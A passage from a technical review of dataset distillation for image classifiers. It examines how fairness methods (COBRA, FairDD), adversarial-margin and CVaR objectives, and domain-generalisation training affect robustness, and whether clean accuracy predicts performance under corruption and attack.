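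Take a class in which 95% of the images belong to one group and 5% to another, and let the groups' average features lie ten units apart. DM aims for the average over all images, which is 0.5 units from the large group and 9.5 from the small one. More generally, let $\pi_a$ be the share of group $a$ in the class, $\bar\phi_a$ its average features and $\bar\phi$ the average over the whole class. Then

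$$\|\bar\phi_a - \bar\phi\| \leq \sum_{a' \neq a} \pi_{a'} \,\|\bar\phi_a - \bar\phi_{a'}\|$$

Each term multiplies another group's size by its distance, so a small group is badly placed only if it also looks different from the large ones.

The inequality limits a distance between features, although Moslemi and colleagues describe it in their conference summary as an upper bound on the fairness gap. A model trained on images far from a group's features will plausibly do worse on that group, but the derivation does not quantify the loss of accuracy.

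COBRA replaces DM's target with a barycentre, the point with the smallest total distance to the group averages when every group counts equally:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \sum_{a} d(\bar\phi_a, m)$$

The main experiments use a squared distance for $d$, which makes $m^*$ the mean of the group averages. In the example, $m^*$ lies five units from each group.

With two groups, no point has a smaller worst-case distance than the barycentre. With three or more, the barycentre can do worse than the ordinary average. For example, if three groups lie on a line at 0, 1 and 10 and contain a quarter, a quarter and half of the images, the ordinary average is 5.25, and no group is more than 5.25 away. The barycentre is 3.67, which is 6.33 from the third group. Moslemi and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the ordinary average is no closer in direction than the barycentre to the group that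 is worst off under COBRA. With three or more groups, the barycentre is generally not equally close to every group, although their conference summary describes it that way.

### Gaps between groups on seven benchmarks

Moslemi and colleagues measured fairness by the largest difference in accuracy between two groups of the same class:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{y,\,a,\,a'} \left| P(\hat y = y \mid y, a) - P(\hat y = y \mid y, a') \right|$$

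where $\hat y$ is the prediction for an image of class $y$. A single bad combination determines the result. On coloured digits, a gap of 100 points means that the model always recognises some digit in one colour and never in another.

They compared COBRA with FairDD, an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues, which computes a separate matching loss for each group and averages the losses. In the five artificially biased datasets, 90% of each class belongs to its usual group. The test sets contain equal numbers from every group. The table shows the gap in percentage points at 50 IPC, with accuracy in brackets.

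| Dataset | Full data | DM | DM with FairDD | DM with COBRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10-S (colour or greyscale) | 49.0 (69.7%) | 73.2 (45.3%) | 25.4 (57.7%) | 16.7 (57.9%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, coloured garments | 78.4 (83.0%) | 100.0 (49.9%) | 25.7 (81.4%) | 21.0 (82.9%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, coloured backgrounds | 90.6 (77.8%) | 100.0 (36.7%) | 25.2 (78.5%) | 21.4 (79.8%) |
| MNIST, coloured digits | 10.1 (97.7%) | 100.0 (59.6%) | 10.6 (96.1%) | 8.1 (96.9%) |
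| MNIST, coloured backgrounds | 10.3 (97.7%) | 100.0 (48.8%) | 8.5 (96.4%) | 7.5 (96.8%) |
| UTKFace (age, grouped by race) | 43.6 (83.3%) | 53.5 (72.3%) | 38.8 (74.2%) | 35.0 (74.8%) |
| BFFHQ (age, grouped by gender) | 64.0 (72.7%) | 60.3 (62.9%) | 24.1 (72.6%) | 15.1 (72.5%) |

COBRA reduces the gap substantially and consistently. The gap is smaller than with the unmodified method in all 84 comparisons, and smaller than with FairDD in 75. These comparisons cover the seven datasets, three set sizes and four base methods (DC, DM, IDC and CAFE, which aligns features at several layers). On BFFHQ, a model trained on 100 synthetic images matches the accuracy of one trained on the full dataset, with less than a quarter of the gap. However, the full-data model was trained without any group balancing. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a random sample of real images with equal numbers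 from each group. Anyone with the labels that COBRA needs could draw such a sample, and samples of this kind worked very well on Waterbirds.

Some of the small gaps are worthless because the model is close to guessing, and a model that guesses treats every group alike. With IDC at 100 IPC, COBRA's gap on BFFHQ is only 5.3 points, but accuracy is 50.9% in a task with two classes. The same happens with trajectory matching, where COBRA trains separate networks on each group and averages their weights to form the target. On BFFHQ at 10 IPC, this cut the gap from 33.0 to 9.1 points but also lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 51.9%. On CIFAR10-S, the same change narrowed the gap and raised accuracy from 26.4% to 36.3%.

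Two experiments on CIFAR10-S test the effects of group size and group difference separately. When the usual group's share of each class rose from 60% to 85%, the gap rose from 27 to 79 points with DM, from 14 to 53 with the full data and only from 9 to 13 with COBRA. Moslemi and colleagues then held the shares fixed and added a constant colour shift to the minority images. With the full data, the gap stayed at 51 or 52 points at every size of shift, but with DM it grew from 61 to 68, so the extra harm came from the distillation. COBRA's gap also grew, from 16 to 29, which suggests that equal weights don't fully solve the problem when groups look very different.

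It is harder to say why COBRA beats FairDD when both modify DM. Let $\bar\phi_S$ be the average features of the synthetic images and $A$ the number of groups. With DM's squared distance,

$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_a \|\bar\phi_S - \bar\phi_a\|^2 = \|\bar\phi_S - m^*\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The left side is FairDD's average of losses and the right side is COBRA's loss. The constant does not depend on the synthetic images, so both objectives change those images in the same direction. But the gap on CIFAR10-S at 100 IPC is 25.2 points with FairDD and 9.4 with COBRA. If both used the squared distance, the difference must come from batches, step sizes or other settings. The argument does not apply to DC, which compares gradients by cosine similarity.

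### When the group labels are wrong

Moslemi and colleagues also tested COBRA with faulty labels. They picked a fraction of the training images at random and gave each a wrong group label. These are the gaps with DM at 10 IPC:

| Group labels | MNIST, coloured backgrounds | CIFAR10-S | BFFHQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain DM) | 100.0 | 56.3 | 44.8 |
| All correct | 13.0 | 20.2 | 15.7 |
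| 10% wrong | 13.3 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| 20% wrong | 14.7 | 31.5 | 28.1 |
| 50% wrong | 17.9 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

They interpret this as reasonable robustness to moderate noise. On BFFHQ, however, getting 10% of the labels wrong undoes about a third of the improvement and lowers accuracy from 69.5% to 63.7%, slightly below plain DM. This happens because only 0.5% of each BFFHQ class belongs to the smaller group, so a few mislabelled images from the larger group can outnumber the real members.

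In the last row, half of the group labels are wrong. CIFAR10-S and BFFHQ have two groups each, so these labels are no better than random. Both labelled groups then contain the same mixture of images and the barycentre is DM's ordinary target, so the gap should return to DM's level. On CIFAR10-S it stays 19 points lower, more than half of COBRA's total improvement there, so something other than group information must have lowered it. One possible cause is that COBRA processes a separate batch of real images for every group, so it may see more real images per update.

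The coloured digits show the same pattern. With ten groups, half of the labels wrong and 90% of each digit on its usual background, that background still has about 84% of the weight in COBRA's target, close to the 90% it has in DM's. However, the gap is 18 points instead of 100.

In another test, labels were missing rather than wrong. Moslemi and colleagues filled them in by clustering the raw pixels and giving each cluster its most common known label. With 5% of the labels known, the gap was 41.6 points on BFFHQ and 52.9 on CIFAR10-S, hardly better than plain DM. With 75% known, the gap on CIFAR10-S was still 43.5 points. At most a quarter of its labels could have been wrong, yet the result was worse than when half of them were wrong. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the tests with faulty labels are weak evidence of how much label quality matters.

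### Adversarial margins and a corruption table

C²R, which Li and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, targets robustness to adversarial attacks. It uses the margin $g(x)$, the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. For each image, a short attack finds a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss, and the image's difficulty score is $\max(0,\, 1 - g(x + \delta))$. Distillation then uses the images with the highest difficulty scores first, on the reasoning that attacks succeed where the margin is smallest and an average over all images would hide those cases. An added loss pulls each image's features towards those of its perturbed copy and of other images in its class, and pushes them away from those of other classes. On CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC, the ordering and the added loss together raised average accuracy under attack from 24.8% to 28.4%.

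Li and colleagues also repeated the tests that Vahidian and colleagues had used for the CVaR method, and found that C²R did better in most of them. Their table has a single column for the CVaR method, but the original paper reports two versions, one built on GLaD and one on IDC. Both versions appear here with the original paper's figures, all at 10 IPC.

| Test | GLaD with CVaR | C²R | IDC with CVaR |
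| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 50.2% | 60.4% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, worst cluster | 46.7% | 48.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 49.5% | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 39.0% | 42.2% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, inverted colours | 13.0% | 14.1% | 26.5% |
| ImageNet-10, clean | 55.2% | 54.6% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet-10, worst cluster | 47.1% | 48.9% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet-10, noise | 53.9% | 54.8% | 68.8% |
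| ImageNet-10, blur | 54.6% | 57.0% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet-10, inverted colours | 21.6% | 24.0% | 30.3% |

Li and colleagues list the competing method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 60.2%, but this is almost certainly an error for 50.2%, because their other nine figures for that method match the GLaD version exactly. At 60.2%, the two methods look equal on clean images and C²R looks better under every alteration. At 50.2%, C²R starts ten points ahead on clean images but leads by only about three under noise and blur. Its accuracy drops by 7.8 points under noise and 18.2 under blur, compared with 0.7 and 11.2 for the competing method, so by that measure C²R is the less robust of the two on CIFAR-10.

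C²R's clean accuracy is also puzzling. In their main results, Li and colleagues report 48.3% on CIFAR-10, 12 points lower than in the corruption table at the same set size. The lower figure is inconsistent with that table's 48.5% accuracy on the worst cluster, which cannot exceed accuracy on the whole test set. The two results presumably come from different training set-ups. On ImageNet-10, C²R scores higher on blurred images than on clean ones, which is odd because blurring is meant to make the task harder.

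The IDC version of the CVaR method and plain IDC, which has no robust objective, both beat C²R in every row. IDC packs several training pictures into each stored image and C²R may not, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether margins or CVaR make the better objective. But for someone who can store only 100 images and expects noisy or blurred inputs, plain IDC looks like a better choice than C²R. Li and colleagues did not run the corruption tests on C²R without its two additions, so it is unclear whether wider adversarial margins helped against noise and blur.

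### What the designer must know in advance

SGS requires the designer to know which domain each training image came from, or to rely on clustering the images by style. It requires no knowledge of the domain where the model will be used, and its experiments meet this condition by leaving one domain out completely.

COBRA requires more specific knowledge because every training image needs a group label before distillation starts. Balancing a set by gender does not specifically protect groups defined by race, so anyone who later wants to protect those groups has to distil again. These labels are often self-reported or inferred, so some will be wrong. Each step takes 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as usual with two groups, and three to four times as long with ten.

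Like the CVaR method, C²R uses only class labels, but it also needs an attack model that specifies the kind of perturbation to expect and its maximum size. On CIFAR-10 at 10 IPC, C²R classifies 29% of images correctly under a standard attack that may change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range, but fewer than 1% when the limit is 8/255.

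## Whether accuracy on clean tests predicts robustness

If the training sets with the best clean accuracy were also the most robust, designers could tune a method on ordinary test images, without group labels, domain labels or attack models. Anyone who chooses a method by its published clean accuracy assumes some version of this.

Accuracy on clean images might predict only which of two training sets will do better on blurred images, or it might also predict how much accuracy each will lose. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two models that keep their ranking under a shift, although the more accurate one loses more. It falls from 90% to 76%, a loss of 14 points, while the other falls from 80% to 75%, a loss of 5.

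### A line through thousands of models

Older theory allows almost any relation between the two accuracies. For a model $f$, a training distribution $D$ and a shifted distribution $D'$, it offers bounds of the form

$$\big|\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f) - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)\big| \leq d(D, D')$$

where $d$ measures how much the two distributions differ. If they differ a lot, a model with high clean accuracy could do well or badly under the shift.

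Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much tighter relation by experiment. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its clean accuracy. For most shifts the points fell close to a straight line after a probit transform of both accuracies:

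$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the shift. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line explains, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test images | $R^2$ |
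| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog, from CIFAR-10-C | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness, from CIFAR-10-C | 0.940 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wild animals), pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |

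Where the fit is tight and the line slopes upwards, clean accuracy predicts both how models rank under the shift and how much accuracy each one loses. The size of that drop varies between models. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$. A model with 95% clean accuracy then scores 87% under the shift, one with 70% scores 51%, and one with 40% scores 23%. The drops are 8, 19 and 17 points, although all three models are on the same line. A larger drop therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is unusually fragile.

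In the experiment most relevant to compressed training sets, Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the line relating clean accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy for models trained on the full set ($R^2 = 0.99$). They found the same for CINIC-10, fog and the satellite images. Training on fewer random examples lowers accuracy under these shifts by about as much as the drop in clean accuracy implies.

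The smallest of those subsets had 500 images, the same number as a CIFAR-10 set at 50 IPC, so the results don't cover sets of 100 images. They also don't cover sets that aren't random samples, which include every distilled set and most coresets. A coreset of hard examples has a different distribution from the full data, and distilled images may hardly resemble photographs. Training on either could produce models above or below the line.

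The relation also fails for some shifts on ordinary training data. The clearest exception in CIFAR-10-C is Gaussian noise, which matters here because Vahidian and colleagues used it to test distilled sets. Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation using a simple model with normally distributed data, in which how well the relation holds depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance.

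### Accuracy beyond the line

If a trend explains most of the accuracy under shift, a robust model is one that does better than the trend. Taori and colleagues call this effective robustness and define it as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy under shift that the baseline predicts for a model with clean accuracy $x$. They fitted the baseline to 78 ImageNet models trained without any special measures for robustness. A model on the trend has $\rho = 0$.

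A positive $\rho$ doesn't make a method useful, because the method might lower both accuracies and still end up above the trend. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy under shift that a method causes:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

Here $f'$ is the model with the method and $f$ is the same model without it. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks show why both numbers matter. On a test of small changes between video frames, their accuracy averaged 6.7 points above the trend. But their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so the ordinary models were on average more accurate on the shifted frames.

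Random subsets of the real data would be a natural baseline for compressed sets. One would train models on random subsets of many sizes, plot their accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on clean data, and check whether a distilled set lies above the resulting curve. Vahidian and colleagues tested random images under shift at only one size, so their results give only one point on that curve.

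### Distilled sets under noise and blur

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 at 10 IPC, random images have the lowest clean accuracy, GLaD is in the middle and IDC has the highest. The order is the same under noise, under blur and on the worst cluster, for both datasets. Clean accuracy therefore predicts the ranking in all six comparisons. (On inverted ImageNet-10 images, GLaD falls below random images.)

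The losses follow no such order. The table shows the share of accuracy kept, which is accuracy under the shift divided by clean accuracy.

| Test | Random | GLaD | IDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 95% | 94% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, worst cluster | 84% | 86% | 94% |
| ImageNet-10, noise | 91% | 95% | 90% |
| ImageNet-10, blur | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| ImageNet-10, worst cluster | 67% | 69% | 84% |

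IDC keeps the smallest share of its clean accuracy under blur on CIFAR-10 and the largest on ImageNet-10. On the worst cluster, it keeps the largest share in both cases. The share also favours weak models, because guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time with or without noise. Subtracting those 10 points from every score before dividing lowers the shares under noise on CIFAR-10 to 93% for random images, 93% for GLaD and 82% for IDC, so chance accuracy alone does not explain IDC's larger loss.

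A comparison between IDC and IDM holds clean accuracy fixed. Both scored 67.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images in the experiments of Vahidian and colleagues, but IDM scored 61.8% under noise and IDC only 57.2%. The gap under blur was even wider. These are the scores for the unmodified methods and for GLaD with the CVaR objective at two sizes:

| Training set | IPC | Clean | Noise | Blur | Inverted colours | Worst cluster |
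| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC | 10 | 67.5% | 57.2% | 48.3% | 25.6% | 63.3% |
| IDM | not stated | 67.5% | 61.8% | 54.5% | 20.3% | 62.1% |
| PDD | 50 | 67.9% | 58.2% | 48.9% | 25.7% | 63.9% |
| DREAM | 50 | 69.4% | 58.8% | 50.1% | 25.7% | 64.7% |
| GLaD with CVaR | 10 | 50.2% | 49.5% | 39.0% | 13.0% | 46.7% |
| GLaD with CVaR | 50 | 62.5% | 55.7% | 41.1% | 18.0% | 56.6% |

The IDM set is probably five times as large as the IDC set. In the paper that introduced IDM, Zhao and colleagues reported clean accuracy of 58.6% at 10 IPC and exactly 67.5% at 50 IPC. *DD-RobustBench* independently measured similar values, 58.8% and 67.8%. So the two sets have the same clean accuracy but take up different amounts of storage.

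IDM's larger training set doesn't obviously explain why it loses less accuracy under corruption. GLaD with CVaR, the only method in the table with results at two sizes, loses more at the larger size. Going from 10 to 50 images per class raised its clean accuracy by 12.3 points, its accuracy under noise by 6.2 and its accuracy under blur by 2.1. If IDM behaved the same way, its larger set would have increased its loss.

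The results for PDD and DREAM support the same conclusion if both sets are 50 IPC, as Vahidian and colleagues label them. DREAM is 1.9 points ahead of IDM on clean images but 3.0 points behind under noise and 4.4 behind under blur. The label might be a mistake, because DREAM builds on IDC, for which they measured 74.5% at that size. But *DD-RobustBench* reports 69.0% for DREAM with 50 IPC, which fits the label.

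The cause of IDM's advantage is unclear. IDM, IDC and DREAM all pack several images into each stored one, so packing probably doesn't explain it. IDM matches average features, whereas IDC and DREAM match gradients, and that may matter. But IDM isn't more robust in every case. It scores about five points below the other three on inverted colours.

### How little a few points can settle

An attempt to calculate IDC's effective robustness under noise shows how much is missing. The baseline has to pass through the one random subset with a noise score, at 37.2% clean and 35.4% under noise. Its slope is unknown. With a slope of 1 on the probit scale, the baseline predicts 65.8% under noise for a set with IDC's clean accuracy, so

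$$\rho = 57.2 - 65.8 = -8.6$$

points. With a slope of 0.5, the baseline predicts 50.6%, and $\rho$ becomes +6.6 points. The lower slope isn't far-fetched, since GLaD with CVaR follows almost exactly that slope between 10 and 50 IPC. The same result for IDC could therefore mean that it is unusually fragile or unusually robust.

Half a dozen training sets, which differ in size and method, are too few to establish or rule out a trend for distilled data. Miller and colleagues used 790 models for fog alone. Under noise, even ordinary models follow no reliable line. The difference between IDM and IDC is better supported. It is 4.6 points under noise and 6.2 under blur, while the variation between runs was at most 1.1 points, so equal clean accuracy doesn't guarantee equal accuracy under corruption.

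### Variants of one method

Clean accuracy ranks variants of a single method more reliably. Vahidian and colleagues ran GLaD with CVaR at 50 images per class, using 5, 10, 20 and 30 clusters. Ten clusters gave the highest clean accuracy, followed by 5, 20 and 30. The order was the same under noise, blur and inverted colours, and on the worst cluster. Several of the gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, but the agreement is what one would expect if small changes to a method raise or lower clean accuracy and robustness together.

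Changing how a method stores images can raise accuracy on clean tests but lower it under corruption. In the FreD paper's ImageNette tests, packed images scored almost eight points higher than plain pixels on clean images but did worse on corrupted ones.

Clean accuracy predicts how training sets rank under corruption fairly well when the gap between them is very large, as between IDC and random photographs, or when they differ only in minor settings. When they differ in method or storage scheme, a set that leads by less than about ten points on clean tests can do worse under corruption. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a distilled set will lose under corruption.

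### Unseen domains

Clean accuracy can predict how well ordinary models classify images from new sources. Taori and colleagues found that it explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 95% of the variation on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. These fits include only models trained on standard ImageNet without robustness measures.

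Clean accuracy does not predict accuracy on every new source. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, the task is to detect tumours, and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% clean accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but clean accuracy was still a poor predictor of which models would work.

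Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as image corruption, often carried over weakly or not at all to natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always work. Distillation shrinks the training set and adds no variety beyond that of the original images unless it brings in outside knowledge, for example through a pretrained generator.

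The few relevant results for distilled sets also suggest caution about predicting robustness from clean accuracy. On Digits-DG, SGS beat plain DM on the domain left out of training without being more accurate on the familiar domains, while two methods newer than DM did worse than DM. Without a baseline for each domain, these results can't show whether any of the sets lies above the trend. Anyone who expects a new style of image should test on a domain left out of the training data, because clean accuracy can't replace that test.

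### Subgroups

Miller and colleagues found that clean accuracy can predict performance on the worst group in satellite images. They took each model's accuracy on the region of the world where it did worst, and a linear fit against clean accuracy still explained 98% of the variation. Better models recognised more buildings and land uses in every region, including the worst one.

Accuracy on clean tests won't predict robustness if a model gains that accuracy from a spurious feature. For example, models trained on different Waterbirds coresets can have nearly the same average accuracy on clean test data but very different worst-group accuracy.

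Vahidian and colleagues' worst-cluster results are closer to the satellite pattern. IDC, IDM, PDD and DREAM all score between 62% and 65% on the worst cluster, and none loses more than 5.4 points. But the clusters group test images by pixel colour, and each contains every class. They are not designed to isolate images that break a link between label and background. These results support using clean accuracy as a rough guide when groups differ mainly in appearance, but not when a spurious feature separates the groups, in which case worst-group accuracy has to be measured directly.

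### Adversarial attacks

Attacks can reverse a ranking based on clean accuracy. *DD-RobustBench* trained networks on sets from nine distillation methods and attacked the networks with the best clean accuracy. One of its attacks, PGD, takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the model's loss. For DC on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 29.7% at 1 IPC to 55.1% at 50 IPC, but accuracy fell from 12.2% to 1.9% when PGD could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range.

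How much the ranking changes depends on the strength of the attack. The table shows results for the same DC sets and the full dataset under AutoAttack, which combines four attacks.

| Test | DC, 1 IPC | DC, 10 IPC | DC, 50 IPC | Full data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 29.7% | 46.1% | 55.1% | 84.5% |
| Limit of 1/255 | 23.5% | 28.7% | 30.0% | 41.8% |
| Limit of 2/255 | 18.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 12.4% |
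| Limit of 3/255 | 13.9% | 8.1% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Limit of 4/255 | 10.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

With the weakest attack, the models rank in the same order by accuracy as on clean images. At 2/255, the order is completely reversed. A very weak attack removes few correct answers, so the model that had the most still has the most. Under a stronger attack, only images far from a class boundary are still classified correctly. At 4/255, about a third of the correct answers remain correct for DC at 1 IPC, compared with 3% at 50 IPC and fewer than 1% for the full data.

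The same thing happens when one compares methods at a fixed size. A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across the nine methods at 10 IPC on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.87 at 1/255, 0.50 at 2/255 and −0.12 at 4/255. The decline is steep, though the sample is small and SRe2L uses a different network from most of the others.

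*DD-RobustBench* concludes that distilled sets are generally more robust than the original data and that smaller ones are often more robust than larger ones. Both conclusions depend on the strength of the attack. Of the benchmark's 45 distilled sets for CIFAR-10 (nine methods at five sizes), only three beat the full dataset under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 1/255, while 43 do at 2/255.

The benchmark compares sets mainly by their drop rate, which is one minus the share of accuracy kept:

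$$\text{drop rate} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{attack}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The drop rate makes the smallest sets look good even where models trained on them are least accurate. At 1/255, DC's drop rate is 21% at 1 IPC and 45% at 50 IPC, but the model trained on the larger set is more accurate.

Clean and robust accuracy sometimes rise together even against stronger attacks. With D4M, which uses a generative model, going from 1 to 50 IPC raised clean accuracy from 23.4% to 69.8% and accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 8.9% to 23.1%. On ImageNet-1K, a model trained on the full dataset did better than one trained on SRe2L's distilled set at 50 IPC, both on clean images (69.8% against 46.1%) and under the same attack (2.7% against 0.1%). The ImageNet-1K comparison matters little, though, because both models are practically useless under attack.

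Tuning a method for clean accuracy can reduce robustness in ways that clean tests don't show. *DD-RobustBench* varied how many pieces IDC packs into each stored image, at 10 images per class on CIFAR-10, and attacked the resulting models with PGD at 2/255.

| Pieces per stored image | Clean | Under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.8% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 21.2% |
| 9 | 63.5% | 15.6% |
| 16 | 61.2% | 9.6% |

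Going from one piece to four raises clean accuracy by ten points with almost no loss under attack. Going from four to nine raises clean accuracy by another 1.5 points but lowers accuracy under attack by 5.7 points. A designer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose nine. The benchmark paper attributes the loss to the lower resolution of each piece, which removes important detail. Augmentation has a similar but milder effect. With DSA, switching from horizontal flips alone to the full set of augmentations raised clean accuracy from 49.2% to 52.9% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 22.7% to 20.0%.

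Clean accuracy therefore predicts the ranking under very weak attacks, but not at somewhat higher limits that are still small. It is unclear whether robustness to attacks also predicts robustness to corruption. IDM had the highest accuracy of the nine methods at all four AutoAttack limits at 10 IPC, and it was also the most robust to noise and blur in Vahidian and colleagues' tests. The two kinds of robustness may have something in common, but this is only one method, and the same IDM set did worse than IDC on inverted colours.

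## Whether later training can repair a fragile training set

A fragile distilled set would matter less if users could restore robustness when they train a model on it. The designer could then aim for clean accuracy alone and leave new styles, noise and rare groups to the user. Moslemi and colleagues argue against leaving rare groups to the user, because distillation amplifies the bias in the original data. They conclude that the distilled set has to be made fair when it is built.

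Later training can't recover what the set no longer contains. When DM distilled the coloured digits, none of its ten images per class had an unusual colour, and no reweighting of those ten images would have brought the unusual colours back. The user has to add information from somewhere else. Augmentation adds the knowledge that certain changes to an image leave its label intact. A pretrained network brings what it learned from other data, and adaptation at test time draws on the test images themselves. (Soft labels also bring in outside information.)

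### Training for unseen domains

Domain generalisation methods train models to work on domains absent from the training data. *Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation* tests three of them on PACS sets distilled with DM at 10 images per class, or only 70 images per set. FACT mixes the strengths of the wave patterns in different images but keeps their positions, which changes an image's style more than its shapes. MixStyle also mixes styles, but inside the network, by mixing the means and standard deviations of features. AdvFreq alters the strengths of wave patterns so that the network can't rely on a few frequencies as a shortcut.

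The table shows accuracy on the domain left out of distillation. It includes SGS as a comparison because SGS changes the distilled images but not the later training.

| Method | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DM | 48.0% | 27.9% | 33.8% | 32.6% | 35.6% | 1.0× |
| DM, then FACT | 45.3% | 31.6% | 35.5% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 2.1× |
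| DM, then MixStyle | 47.1% | 27.8% | 33.9% | 31.8% | 35.2% | 1.2× |
| DM, then AdvFreq | 41.4% | 31.7% | 31.5% | 40.5% | 36.3% | 6.8× |
| DM with SGS | 53.8% | 28.4% | 35.1% | 37.2% | 38.6% | 1.0× |

The paper concludes that such repairs bring marginal gains or do harm, which fairly describes the averages. FACT, the best of the three, closes only 8% of the gap between DM and the 49.7% that training on the full data gives.

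However, some large effects on individual domains partly cancel out in the averages. AdvFreq gains 7.9 points on sketches and loses 6.6 on photographs, both well beyond the variation between runs. SGS leads overall only because of its result on photographs. Over the other three domains, AdvFreq averages 34.6%, FACT 33.8%, SGS 33.6% and plain DM 31.4%. AdvFreq would be a better choice than SGS for someone who knew that the new images would be sketches.

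The paper attributes these results to the limited diversity of small synthetic sets, but this doesn't explain why one method helps so much on sketches and hurts so much on photographs. The obvious controls are to apply the same three methods to 70 random real images and to the full data. The paper reports neither, so the methods might be just as erratic on real images.

The objection about training time is also weaker than it looks, because AdvFreq takes 6.8 times as long on a set of only 70 images. The full data for three PACS domains has at least 6,000 images, so an epoch on it should still take more than ten times as long as an epoch of AdvFreq on the distilled set. The extra time matters mainly to people who train many networks on the same set, though that is one of the main uses of distillation.

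### Gains on familiar images

Vahidian and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained models on GLaD sets with three other domain-generalisation methods, MMD, RSC and HYPO, and all three raised accuracy. MMD brings the feature distributions of different domains together. RSC hides the features that the network relies on most, so it must learn from the rest. HYPO pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes the classes apart.

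| Training method | CIFAR-10, GLaD | CIFAR-10, GLaD with CVaR | ImageNet-10, GLaD | ImageNet-10, GLaD with CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 46.7% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 55.2% |
| MMD | 47.1% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 56.5% |
| RSC | 47.9% | 52.5% | 52.4% | 56.8% |
| HYPO | 49.0% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 58.1% |

However, the numbers in the first row exactly match the clean accuracies from the paper's main experiment, so the test images were almost certainly unaltered ones from the original source, even though the training methods were designed for unseen domains. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 also aren't divided into domains, and the paper does not explain what MMD treated as a domain.

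This removes most of the conflict between the two sets of results, because a training method can raise accuracy on familiar images and do little for a new style. Only the PACS experiment tests a shift, and it gives little evidence that later training restores robustness.

Some uncertainty remains because the two experiments share no training method and start from different kinds of image. GLaD's generator produces more natural-looking images than DM does. If domain-generalisation methods fail on distilled sets because the images look unnatural, they should work better on GLaD sets. Nobody seems to have tested them on GLaD sets with an unseen domain. Testing the HYPO models under noise and blur would be an easy first step.

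In the table, GLaD distilled with CVaR and trained the ordinary way beats plain GLaD trained with HYPO on both datasets. The two improvements roughly add up. On CIFAR-10, CVaR alone gains 3.5 points and HYPO alone gains 2.3, while together they gain 6.5. At least for clean accuracy, a better training method does not replace a better distilled set, but the two can be combined.

### An early test of augmentation

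The 2023 ablation in *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* found that DSA's augmentation slightly raised resistance to DeepFool. The study switched the augmentation on or off during distillation, so the two versions of each set contain different images. The result therefore gives slight support to building robustness into the set, but it doesn't test whether later training can repair a fragile one. *DD-RobustBench* later found that stronger augmentation with DSA lowered accuracy under a different attack, PGD, so it is unclear whether the augmentation helps or harms robustness. Neither result concerns noise, blur or new styles.

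### Starting from a pretrained network

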